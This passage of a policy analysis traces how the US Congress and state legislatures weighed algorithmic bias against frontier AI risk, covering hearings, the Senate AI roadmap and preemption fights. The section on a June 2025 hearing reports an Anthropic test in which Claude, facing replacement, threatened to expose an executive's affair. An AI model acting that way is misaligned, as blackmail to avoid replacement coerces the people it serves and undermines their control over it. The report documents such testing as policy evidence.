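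Schiff's next study, *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), covers the 1,477 messages about AI that members of Congress posted on Twitter from 2017 to 2019. It uses keyword lists to identify the same three frames, and a message could contain more than one. Over the period, the ethics frame rose from almost none of the messages to about half, and competition with other countries rose from almost none to about a quarter. Innovation appeared in between 20% and 50% of messages in any given week.

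Members took up ethics without dropping innovation, which suggests that frames for AI need not compete. But Schiff had no separate frame for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and his ethics frame included safety as well as bias, so the data can't show whether attention to AGI fell. The sample is also small, with fewer than three messages per seat in Congress over three years.

### The case that frontier risk pushed bias aside

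People who had helped put bias on the agenda made the opposite complaint. In June 2023 Whittaker compared warnings about extinction to a ghost story that was hijacking attention from the problems regulators needed to solve. That month Raji complained of a "sci-fi narrative" that distracted people from problems they could start working on immediately. In October Buolamwini argued that calling hypothetical harms more important than existing ones diverts resources and "legislative attention".

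*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* sets out the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harm. Such talk supposedly encourages investment in AI, lets executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, helps companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write proposals about future systems. The paper accepts that investment rose, with funding for generative AI growing almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but it treats ChatGPT as a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. One of the seven researchers who wrote it works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risk, so readers may want to check the reasoning carefully, though it is sound on this point.

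The last step matters most for Congress, and the hearings offer some support for it. The House's best-known witnesses on facial recognition did not appear in the Senate Judiciary series, and no senator took up Russell's offer to discuss bias.

Concern about catastrophic risk also had financial backing. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It funded them through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, and some worked for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees. Open Philanthropy treated catastrophic risk from AI as a priority, and critics feared that the fellows would steer members of Congress towards the same priority.

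The fellowships are a plausible channel of influence because committee staff help to find and prepare witnesses. Open Philanthropy had also paid for the launch of CSET and given RAND more than $15 million, and both organisations sent a witness to the House Science Committee in June 2023. But RAND's witness, Matheny, ran the organisation and had been a senior technology official in the Biden White House, so he was an obvious person to invite. Nothing in the hearing's record connects either invitation to a fellow, and the committee's leaders raised fairness and discrimination in their opening remarks. Politico later reported that Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were among the companies helping to pay for another group of fellows in Senate offices. The reporting is good evidence that funders had access to Congress, but much weaker evidence that this access led a committee to drop bias.

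### The Insight Forums and the Senate roadmap

The critics' best example is a process that took place mostly outside the committees. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, formed the Senate AI Working Group with fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Instead of holding hearings, the four senators moderated nine closed-door AI Insight Forums between September and December. The group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* reports that more than 150 experts attended and that the forums were meant to include companies, academics, labour unions and civil rights leaders.

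The forums covered innovation, the workforce, elections, privacy and copyright, among other subjects. One was on "High Impact Uses of AI", where discrimination in hiring or lending would naturally come up. The last two were on safeguarding against AI risks and on national security. Judging only by the titles, neither bias nor frontier risk dominated the programme. But the titles don't show how the time was spent, and without public transcripts outsiders can't measure it. The roadmap's appendix links to written statements, which show what participants wanted to say but not what senators asked.

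*Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024), by the environmental group Friends of the Earth and a dozen other organisations, put the share of forum participants with ties to the technology industry at 41%. The organisations also objected that the forum on high-impact uses had no critics of police technology, and that the one on national security had no critics of how officials use technology to police migrants.

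The working group published its roadmap on 15 May 2024. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) describes a 31-page report with recommendations on funding and new legislation. Its largest proposal was that Congress spend at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defence, and Schumer said a similar amount could go to defence, according to Roll Call's *Senate AI road map potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024). Schumer called the plan "balanced". A trade association for software companies praised its focus on innovation.

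Civil rights groups were much less pleased. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected the reactions. Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, found the word "bias" only three times in the report, twice in the appendix. Elsewhere he counted 28 uses of "innovation". Cody Venzke of the ACLU quoted the senators' acknowledgment that "some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact", meaning rules or systems that put one group at a disadvantage even without intent. He wanted audits, notice to the people affected and a human alternative. Venkatasubramanian, who had testified to the Senate in March 2023, wrote of "superficial lip service" to civil rights and bias.

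Counting words is a crude method because a writer can discuss discrimination at length without using the word "bias". But Venzke's quotation supports Overton's point, because it doesn't commit the senators to anything. A few reactions were more positive. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights called the framework "a first small step", and Willmary Escoto of the digital rights group Access Now was glad that the senators wanted existing consumer protection and civil rights laws to apply to AI.

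On 20 May EPIC (2024) and 52 other organisations and advocates released the shadow report that Friends of the Earth and its partners had written. They called on Congress to pass enforceable laws on eleven subjects, including racial justice, immigration, labour, privacy, competition and climate change. Whittaker and Hartzog were among the signatories.

These critics mostly blamed the technology industry. Friends of the Earth and its partners complained of lobbying, campaign contributions and former Schumer aides who had gone to work for large companies. The directors of AI Now, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, called the forums "a stalling tactic" that had diverted the momentum for regulation into a process that industry dominated. EPIC's Calli Schroeder complained of too few meaningful proposals on both safety and other harms. Overton instead thought the weak language on bias signalled that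 senators saw deepfake advertisements against sitting politicians as the greater threat.

Campaigners on extreme risk did not act as though they had won either. A month later, the Future of Life Institute published its own advice on how to carry out the roadmap. *Turning Vision into Action* (2024) begins with AGI and the testing of advanced systems, then covers topics including liability, national security and export controls. None of its chapter titles mentions discrimination, and the shadow report's eleven headings do not include catastrophic risk. Each group wanted Congress to turn its own list into law, while the most definite figure the senators gave was the $32 billion.

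The roadmap is good evidence that bias fared badly in the Senate, but not that frontier risk took its place. The senators asked for an analysis of AGI, which is more than they offered on discrimination but far short of a rule. The stalling argument is stronger, and it applies to both subjects. According to Lawfare, Schumer answered that he had never meant the roadmap itself to produce legislation, and that he hoped committees would use it to write bipartisan bills that could pass before the end of the year. Congress passed no broad AI law in 2024.

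### What committees raised at the start of hearings

Charters, staff memos and opening statements are a fair guide to what a committee thought a hearing was about. The table covers seven hearings from earlier sections and marks what members or staff raised in these documents or statements, excluding witnesses' statements. "Advanced AI" here means general intelligence, loss of control or human extinction.

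| Hearing | Majority | Bias | Advanced AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Commerce subcommittee, November 2016 | Republican | No | No | Announcement of a broad overview; Musk's warning came up at the hearing |
| House Science, June 2018 | Republican | Yes | Yes | Charter on general intelligence; Democrats' statements on biased data |
| House Oversight, May 2019 | Democratic | Yes | No | Staff memo, mostly on surveillance |
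| House Science, June 2019 | Democratic | Yes | In passing | Baird on bias; Lucas recalled the 2018 hearing |
| Senate Judiciary subcommittee, May 2023 | Democratic | Yes | No | Blumenthal on housing discrimination and jobs |
| House Science, June 2023 | Republican | Yes | Yes | Lofgren on discrimination and "existential risks" |
| Senate Judiciary subcommittee, July 2023 | Democratic | No | Yes | Blumenthal on a machine out of control |

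The table illustrates the pattern but does not measure it, because the seven hearings are not a random sample and a single sentence counts as much as a whole speech. The May 2023 row shows how this can mislead. Blumenthal's opening said more about discrimination than about loss of control, yet that hearing did more than any other to publicise frontier risk, mainly because of who was testifying.

The House Science Committee accounts for all three rows in which both subjects came up, under chairs from both parties. It oversees research and NIST, so both subjects were familiar to it. The Judiciary subcommittee raised bias at one hearing and loss of control at the next, ten weeks later, under the same chair. Which subjects came up seems to have depended more on the committee and the chair's choice of topic than on one concern generally displacing the other.

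### What public opinion can show about legislators

The most careful test of the distraction claim studied the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants read five news headlines with opening lines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the answers. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

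If reading about catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, those who had read about it should have worried less about those harms. In the first experiment, they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. Only the second experiment produced a result that supported distraction: ratings of how much immediate harms would matter fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That fall narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it disappeared when a third, larger experiment repeated the measure. Across the groups, people consistently thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

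The result is good evidence that ordinary people can start worrying about one AI risk without worrying less about another. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data, and they reported the result even though it contradicted them. But participants could give every risk a high rating, whereas a committee chair with one free hearing slot has to choose. The participants also read a few headlines once, while members of Congress hear from lobbyists, staff and colleagues for years.

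Voters' opinions might still affect members indirectly. If the public had stopped caring about bias, members would have had an electoral reason to drop it, but the experiments suggest that alarming headlines did not make the public stop caring. It is also unclear whether members follow the public on this subject at all. In his 2024 study, Schiff compared Congress's messages on Twitter with almost 4.9 million public ones that used the hashtag "#AI". In weeks when the public posted unusually often about AI and innovation, Congress posted about 20% more than usual on the subject. The increase for ethics was 13%, which could not be distinguished from chance.

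People who post under "#AI" are not typical voters, and only about 5% of their messages touched on ethics, so they may have given Congress little to respond to. Still, if public concern about ethics had no detectable effect on members, steady public concern would do little to keep a committee from losing interest. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating AI as if it were human, similarly concludes that the experiments count against the idea that individuals get distracted, but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also reports the contrary argument of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

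### What state committees wrote about

State reports on AI provide evidence about officials rather than voters. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 had published reports, nearly all after the release of ChatGPT. The researchers listed every risk in the reports and compared the list with the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 700 risks from 65 documents. They used the repository to represent research on human-computer interaction and related fields.

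| Risk | Share of research documents | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 61% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |

Half of the state reports mentioned that AI systems work better for some groups than for others, and none mentioned an AI pursuing goals of its own. The paper's text gives 13% as the share mentioning weapons and mass harm, but that cannot be right, because no whole number of reports out of 18 comes to 13%. Three reports would be just under 17%, which fits the figure in the table.

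These committees' reports show almost the opposite of what we would expect if alarm about frontier AI automatically displaced attention to bias, even though they were written in the years when that alarm was greatest. But states run schools, benefits offices and police forces, where bias is the more obvious problem, and they leave most national security to Washington. The counts also include any mention, however brief. The comparison partly reflects the choice of catalogue too, since documents written to classify AI risks will list more of them than a report on a state's economy.

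The state committees favoured benefits over risks. Migineishvili and colleagues scored each report from zero to two on how seriously it discussed the benefits and the risks of AI in nine areas. For government services, benefits got 83% of the possible points and risks 58%. For agriculture, no report mentioned a risk. Schiff had found the same priorities in federal documents, and critics of the Senate's roadmap complained that it shared them. In all three cases, the hope of economic gain seems to have drawn more attention than either kind of risk.

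### Party control, ChatGPT and the growing number of hearings

Bias lost some of Congress's attention too early for frontier risk to be the cause. The House Oversight Committee held the last of three hearings in its facial recognition series in January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT. The subject then moved to other committees. In July 2021 a House Judiciary subcommittee heard from Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested after a false match. In January 2024 Cory Booker chaired a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on AI in criminal investigations, which also covered facial recognition. It took place during Blumenthal's series, under the same full committee.

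The change of party control in January 2023 explains part of the shift away from bias in the House, where the Democrats who had led the bias hearings lost their chairmanships. It explains little in the Senate, where Democrats ran the Judiciary Committee throughout 2023 and 2024. Blumenthal, a Democrat with a long record on civil rights, chaired the subcommittee that examined frontier risk most fully. If party control were the main cause, his subcommittee should have given bias the most attention.

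ChatGPT better explains the timing, since interest in AI jumped within months in committees run by both parties. It also increased the total attention Congress gave to AI. Blumenthal's subcommittee had no earlier series on bias, so its six hearings did not replace one. Bias probably took a smaller share of AI hearings after 2022 than in 2019, but it may still have had as many hearings as before. Settling the matter would require counting members' questions by subject, across every committee and the whole decade. Schiff did not attempt such a count, and Leach's study covers only the Judiciary series.

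Cruder measures show little sign that interest in algorithmic bias collapsed. The Algorithmic Accountability Act had almost as many House sponsors in 2025 as in 2019. The Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023, a few months after the extinction warnings made headlines. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" were also higher after those headlines than in the months before. These measures can miss a decline, because a bill can keep its sponsors with no prospect of a vote, foundations often decide on grants months in advance, and searches for any AI topic were likely to rise in 2023.

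Congress did act on one present-day harm during these years. In May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent and requires platforms to remove them on request. Its lead sponsors were Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Ted Cruz, who had chaired the Senate's first AI hearing. Talk of catastrophic AI risk had not stopped Congress from legislating on an existing harm, at least when the victims were easy to identify and both parties wanted the credit.

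## How bias became a partisan issue, and the effect on frontier risk

In 2019 facial recognition looked like a harm both parties could legislate against, and Mark Meadows told a Democratic-led committee that the issue brought progressives and conservatives together. By 2025 a Republican president was ordering agencies not to buy "woke AI", and free-market advocates were asking Congress to override state laws on algorithmic bias. Both parties were uneasy at first, but they had not agreed on a remedy, since Republicans had never sponsored the Algorithmic Accountability Act. The split widened as the remedies became more specific.

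### What divided state legislatures

State lawmakers passed rules on AI while Congress was still holding hearings. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied why only some of those rules divided the parties. They name four things that can make a new subject partisan: how supporters define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who speaks for the proposal, and which existing policy area it becomes attached to.

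In December 2021, 7,355 state legislators were invited to take a survey, and 129 offices in 44 states replied. About 65% of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Some 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans regarded AI's social and ethical risks as a major concern that innovators should take more seriously. The parties differed more on what government should do. While 67% of Democrats chose formal regulation, 38% of Republicans did, and most Republicans preferred looser oversight. On police use of AI, 51% of Democrats thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans.

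Only about 2% of those invited took part, roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. With groups that small, a gap of 15 points could easily be due to chance, so the survey is better evidence of the large disagreements than of the apparent consensus.

The case studies show how the disagreements formed. In 2019 Idaho's Republican-controlled legislature considered a bill requiring proof that software used to help judges decide whether to release defendants before trial was free from bias. One representative denied that such bias existed, and a defence lawyers' group called it a theoretical problem compared with the unfairness of cash bail. The Republican sponsor then dropped the bias test but kept a rule opening the software to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets. The amended bill passed unanimously. The powerful bail insurance industry, which loses business when judges release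 people without bail, supported the bill.

In 2019, both parties in Illinois supported a law requiring employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race and ethnicity of the people they interviewed and hired. It contained no penalties, and one Republican defended it as "dipping our toe in the water", but a small group of Republicans voted against it.

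The closest comparison is Colorado, which in 2021 passed a law requiring insurers to test their pricing for discrimination. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified in favour, ten insurance associations testified against it or asked for radical changes, and no academics testified. The vote followed party lines. A year later the state restricted facial recognition in schools and police forces. Six academics supported that bill, only two witnesses opposed it, and some of the Republicans who had opposed the insurance law voted for it.

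Jacobson and colleagues attribute the Republican votes to the academics and to the decision to combine schools with policing. They call this positioning "subsystem shopping", meaning that advocates look for the policy area with the friendliest politics. But the two Colorado laws also differed in a simpler way, since one regulated private companies and the other the government. Jim Jordan had made the same distinction in Congress in 2020, when he was willing to restrain the FBI but not the private sector.

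The study covers only laws that passed, so it cannot show how often partisanship kept a bill from passing. It also ends before ChatGPT's release and does not address frontier risk. Its findings fit Congress's experience with privacy legislation, where members had to decide whether to include protection from discrimination in a broader deal.

### The civil rights section of the privacy bills

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 would have banned companies from using personal data in ways that discriminate on grounds including race, religion, sex and disability, and required the largest companies to assess the effects of their algorithms. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 53 to 2 in July 2022. Both opponents were California Democrats, so every Republican who voted supported a bill with a civil rights section.

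In return, the bill would have given Republicans a single national standard to replace most state privacy laws. The vote shows only that Republicans would tolerate the section as part of a deal. The bill stalled over other matters. Speaker Nancy Pelosi objected to overriding California's privacy law, and Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought the enforcement provisions were too weak.

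In April 2024 Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who by then chaired the House committee, released a successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, with similar protections against discrimination. By June the House version no longer included them. Press reports attributed the change to pressure from conservatives. Civil rights groups withdrew their support, and on 27 June the committee cancelled its meeting on the bill shortly before it was due to start. House Republican leaders also disliked a provision letting individuals sue companies, so removing the civil rights section did not save the bill.

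The two bills are better evidence of polarisation in Congress than the state cases, because the same committee dealt with nearly the same provision twice in two years. But Republicans had won control of the House in between, so they could insist on removing something they had accepted while in the minority.

### "Woke AI"

Much of the dispute is about disparate impact, the unintended disadvantage to a group that bias audits look for. Supporters of disparate-impact rules treat a gap between groups as a reason to investigate, and employment law lets the employer justify the practice that caused it. Many conservatives reply that a company worried about penalties will adjust its software until the groups' results match, and that doing so treats people differently because of their race or sex. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority.

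In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot produced pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where that was clearly wrong. It suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people. Critics of "woke AI" could now cite Gemini to argue that efforts to correct bias introduced a bias of their own and distorted the truth.

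This complaint soon reached frontier policy. Biden's 2023 executive order covered discrimination as well as dangerous models, and the Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order, saying it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". The same month, the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill to give the AI Safety Institute a basis in law, with an amendment from Ted Cruz that would have barred federal agencies from promoting the idea that AI should be designed to prevent disparate impacts on protected groups. The full Senate never voted on the bill.

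In December 2024 Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published a staff report arguing that the Biden administration had tried to control AI in order to suppress speech. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The order was one of several connected with the AI Action Plan, which told NIST to remove diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework.

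### Clark and Beall on loss of control, June 2025

Members of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party discussed AGI at length on 25 June 2025 in *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), a hearing on competition with China. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chaired it, compared the competition to the space race. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat, played a film clip about machines escaping human control and said he was working on a bill to require AGI to be aligned with human values.

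Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who ran government affairs for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told members that the country was in two races, one with China for economic and military advantage and another towards superintelligence. He called the second "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such systems whichever country built them. He asked Congress for a classified programme to test models for loss of control and use as weapons, and suggested a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent. Three months later Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill for compulsory testing, much of it classified. The bill closely resembles Beall's proposal, but he was not the only person asking for such a programme.

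Jack Clark, by then Anthropic's head of policy, expected AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" to be possible by late 2026 or early 2027. He described an experiment in which Anthropic made its Claude model an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails implying that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, it threatened to expose the affair if it was replaced. Clark said that other companies' models had behaved similarly in tests, and that nobody had seen this behavior outside of tests.

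His focus had changed since 2019, when he told the House Science Committee that government should measure whom AI systems were failing. He still wanted NIST to do the measuring, through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but now it would test for national security threats and for behaviour like the blackmail. He also wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China and faster adoption of AI by American intelligence agencies.

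Republicans took the experiment seriously. Neal Dunn, the Florida member whose written question had prompted Brockman's boat-race example in 2018, asked Clark whether he should worry. Clark said no, because companies published this research and worked with the government on it. Dunn answered that he was "not sure I feel a lot better". Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI systems that could do their own research and rewrite themselves. Beall called that point a clear red line where the danger would begin.

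The China framing also produced an argument against caution. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked whether too much attention to safety would slow the country down, and Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist, answered "Absolutely". Clark disagreed, saying that carmakers compete on airbags and seat belts. But he was less definite when Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether some high-risk systems should face compulsory outside checks. Clark thought it was too early to decide, since the government and companies first had to agree on the tests. Two years earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had told senators that binding rules needed to be in place by 2025 or 2026.

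Nobody on the panel spoke about discrimination in the United States. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, listed bias among the faults of existing models before asking about superintelligence. Krishnamoorthi quoted a description of a Chinese system that could "trigger a Uyghur alarm", meaning it identified members of a persecuted ethnic minority for arrest. Surveillance by face and ethnicity had been central to the bias agenda in 2019, but Krishnamoorthi raised it as something China did.

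### The attempt to bar state AI laws

The June hearing took place during a fight over whether states could regulate AI. On 22 May the House had passed Trump's tax and spending bill by one vote, with a clause that would stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The day before, Amba Kak of AI Now had testified against that approach at a House Energy and Commerce hearing where Republicans criticised European regulation. The moratorium threatened both Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which requires impact assessments of the kind Whittaker had recommended to Congress, and the frontier safety bills then before legislators in California and New York.

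Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked the June panel whether a patchwork of state laws would hold the country back. Beall wanted federal safeguards along with preemption. Clark also preferred a federal law, but told Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, that without one "we should retain optionality to do something at the State level". Beall and Clark were mainly concerned about powerful AI, so they had a reason to protect state laws even though neither was defending rules on bias.

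Opponents in Congress had other concerns. Republican governors wrote to Senate leaders to oppose the clause. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee senator who had raised the country singer's playlist in 2023, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians and worried about children's safety. Cruz negotiated a five-year version with her that had exceptions for both, but she withdrew her support. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said she would have voted against the House bill if she had known it contained the clause.

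On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because the compromise had already collapsed and Cruz himself voted for removal. The defeat did show that enough Republicans to block the moratorium valued state power, children's safety or musicians' rights above a uniform national market, but it is not evidence that they supported state laws on bias.

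### Who spoke for the bias agenda in September 2025

Supporters of preemption returned to the subject that autumn. On 17 September Nancy Mace chaired *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), a House Oversight subcommittee hearing. The president of the Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, again asked for a ten-year pause. The other two witnesses covered different risks. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, discussed superintelligence. He wanted the government to monitor frontier models in real time, restrict chip exports, and invest in research on controlling AI and understanding how it works. When Mace asked for his biggest concern, he said "That we lose control in some manner".

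Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the minority's witness, spoke for the bias agenda, calling for independent audits, disclosure and human oversight of automated decisions. She said she was far more sceptical of AGI and existential threats. *Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee* (Turner Lee, 2025) includes examples similar to those in the 2019 hearings. A child welfare tool had flagged a disproportionate number of Black families for neglect investigations, and social workers had disagreed with its risk scores a third of the time. Massachusetts had reached a $2.5 million settlement with a student lender over software that allegedly disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and noncitizen applicants.

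She argued that both red and blue states were enforcing the law against AI companies. Her red-state example, from Texas, concerned misleading claims about medical AI. It supports her case for letting states act. It also fits the pattern in state legislatures, where Republicans supported rules on secrecy and deception more readily than rules on discrimination.

The members' questions were similarly divided. Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, asked how to stop AI from deepening racial inequality through biased hiring software. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, asked whether the AI workforce should be "colorblind". The hearing illustrates the divide, but only four Republicans and two Democrats asked questions, which is too few to measure it.

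The next day, another subcommittee hearing of the House Judiciary Committee, *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), dealt entirely with preemption. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, offered Congress separate options for frontier models and algorithmic bias, in case it did not want another general moratorium. For frontier models, Congress would override state rules and leave safety and security to NIST and its AI centre. Thierer (2025) added in *Adam Thierer Testimony* that Congress could give both more authority and money. For algorithmic bias, Congress would block state requirements for audits and impact assessments during a system's development. Existing civil rights law would still apply, and states could punish harmful uses afterwards.

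Thierer would assign frontier safety to a federal body with few powers. He would not replace the state rules on bias with anything new, even though impact assessments are most useful before a system has harmed anyone. He could fairly point out that some Democrats had doubts about state rules too. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed his state's law and then asked Congress to preempt laws like it.

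Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas argued against state regulation on national security grounds. He told the subcommittee that AI had made it easier to create biological weapons, so the country needed the best models to defend itself, and that state rules on training could delay them. He accepted one of the main premises of frontier safety but used it to argue for deregulation. His argument is weakened by the fact that most state frontier bills require safety plans and incident reports rather than preventing companies from training models. Frazier also liked the whistleblower protections in the California bill.

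Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University, was the only witness opposed to preemption. He said the states had created most American law on privacy, data breaches and facial recognition. Hank Johnson, the Georgia Democrat who led the minority, warned that a broad law could also wipe out the common law under which injured people sue. He gave the example of parents, some of them in the room, whose children had died or come to harm after using chatbots. Civil rights groups had no witness, though Johnson put a letter from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights into the record.

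Members did not divide neatly by party on frontier risk. Kevin Kiley, a California Republican, came closest to the concerns of safety researchers. He wanted more federal funding for research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and he praised parts of the California bill, including incident reporting. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, said that an earlier state bill on frontier models had overreached on national security. *US House panel divided on 'Californication' of AI regulation, blocking state laws* (Miller, 2025) reported that most members wanted some federal regulation and that several had deep misgivings about a complete moratorium.

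Harm to children had also taken over much of the role that discrimination played in 2019, as the present problem that members could illustrate with individual victims. Akin's *AI Hearings* (2025), a law firm's summary of four hearings held that month, describes one on chatbots and children, led by Hawley, at which Blumenthal called for testing before release. At another, on financial services, Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, praised Singapore's approach to AI experiments for including bias mitigation and regular audits. Members of Congress still raised bias, but those who did were mostly Democrats speaking at hearings called for other purposes.

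### Congress after the moratorium

Efforts to use the annual defence bill to override state AI laws failed late in 2025. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Its main example of a bad law was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the order said might force models to give false results. The order also asked for proposals for a federal law that would override state rules, except those protecting children.

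Fear of advanced AI continued to grow in both parties. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), republished by Rep. Dave Min's office, describes a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable on 16 April 2026. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted that Congress would pass safeguards and imagined finding the house on fire in ten years. Min, a California Democrat, feared a revolution if members ignored AI's effects on their districts. Many members worried about Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company was giving only to selected customers because of its hacking abilities.

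One law would not have addressed all their fears. McGuire worried that a model's moral judgments might restrain the military too much by stopping it from using lethal force. Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, did not think AI would kill everyone but still wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Spencer Overton, who had counted the uses of "bias" in the Senate's 2024 roadmap, urged members to protect the public themselves rather than leave it to companies. The account does not mention algorithmic discrimination.

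That summer the House bills on the testing centre and on frontier models drew support from both parties, but by mid-September Congress had not passed either of them or a general preemption law. Both parties had members willing to support federal work on frontier risk, but there was no comparable agreement on algorithmic bias.

### Did the dispute over bias cost frontier safety Republican support?

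The repeal of Biden's executive order is the best evidence that the partisan dispute over bias affected policy on frontier risk. The order's reporting rule for the largest training runs concerned weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, subjects that many Republicans cared about. The repeal removed this rule along with the provisions on discrimination, after a campaign that had attacked the order for its ideology. Cruz's amendment was attached to a bill about the AI Safety Institute. When the commerce secretary dropped "safety" from the institute's name, he complained of censorship. The December 2025 order used a law on bias to justify measures that also threatened state laws on frontier models.

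Republicans also had other reasons for these decisions. In their platform, they also accused Biden's order of hindering innovation, and critics objected to its use of a law meant for military supply. Trump revoked dozens of Biden's other orders on the day he revoked this one. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, and he spent more of that speech on overregulation than on ideological bias. Republicans who dislike regulation would probably have resisted compulsory testing even if nobody had audited face recognition programs for bias.

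Hawley does not fit this explanation well. His 2023 framework with Blumenthal included liability for civil rights violations, and he later introduced the compulsory testing bill, so association with the bias agenda evidently did not deter him. But he is unusually willing to regulate technology companies, which makes his case weak evidence about other Republicans.

The opposite explanation is that frontier risk avoided the partisan divide because its advocates presented it as a national security issue. In Jacobson and colleagues' terms, the advocates found a friendlier policy area. Beall and Clark spoke to a committee on China, whose Republican members asked about blackmail and self-improving AI. Romney, Moran and Budd had earlier worked with senators from the other side on the threat of AI-made weapons. The government's testing centre also survived the change of president and kept most of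 its technical work once it had a security mission.

Security was part of the subject from the beginning, so "recast" overstates what happened. Brockman warned of an arms race in 2018, and Matheny and Amodei testified about weapons in 2023. A committee created to study China was also bound to discuss AI as a contest with China. The June hearing therefore shows that Republicans would listen to warnings about loss of control in that setting, but it doesn't show that the setting changed their minds.

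Framing AI risk as a security issue also has drawbacks. Members can use the frame to argue for testing and export controls, but also for speed, as Johnson did, or against state safety laws, as Frazier did. It also doesn't guarantee agreement on every danger. In the state survey, 65% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans thought the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed the benefits. The frame seems to work best for harm that an enemy or a runaway system might do to Americans, and less well for harm caused by systems the American government wants to use.

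The evidence fits a limited version of both explanations. The dispute over bias damaged frontier safety most clearly where one document or institution combined both agendas, as Biden's order did. In Congress, bills that dealt only with frontier risk kept some Republican support. But the effect of bias provisions cannot be isolated by comparing sponsors' parties, because the bills also differed in whom they regulated and how strictly. A better test would be to ask Republican legislators about the same frontier bill with and without a section on discrimination. Neither Jacobson and colleagues nor Leach attempted this.
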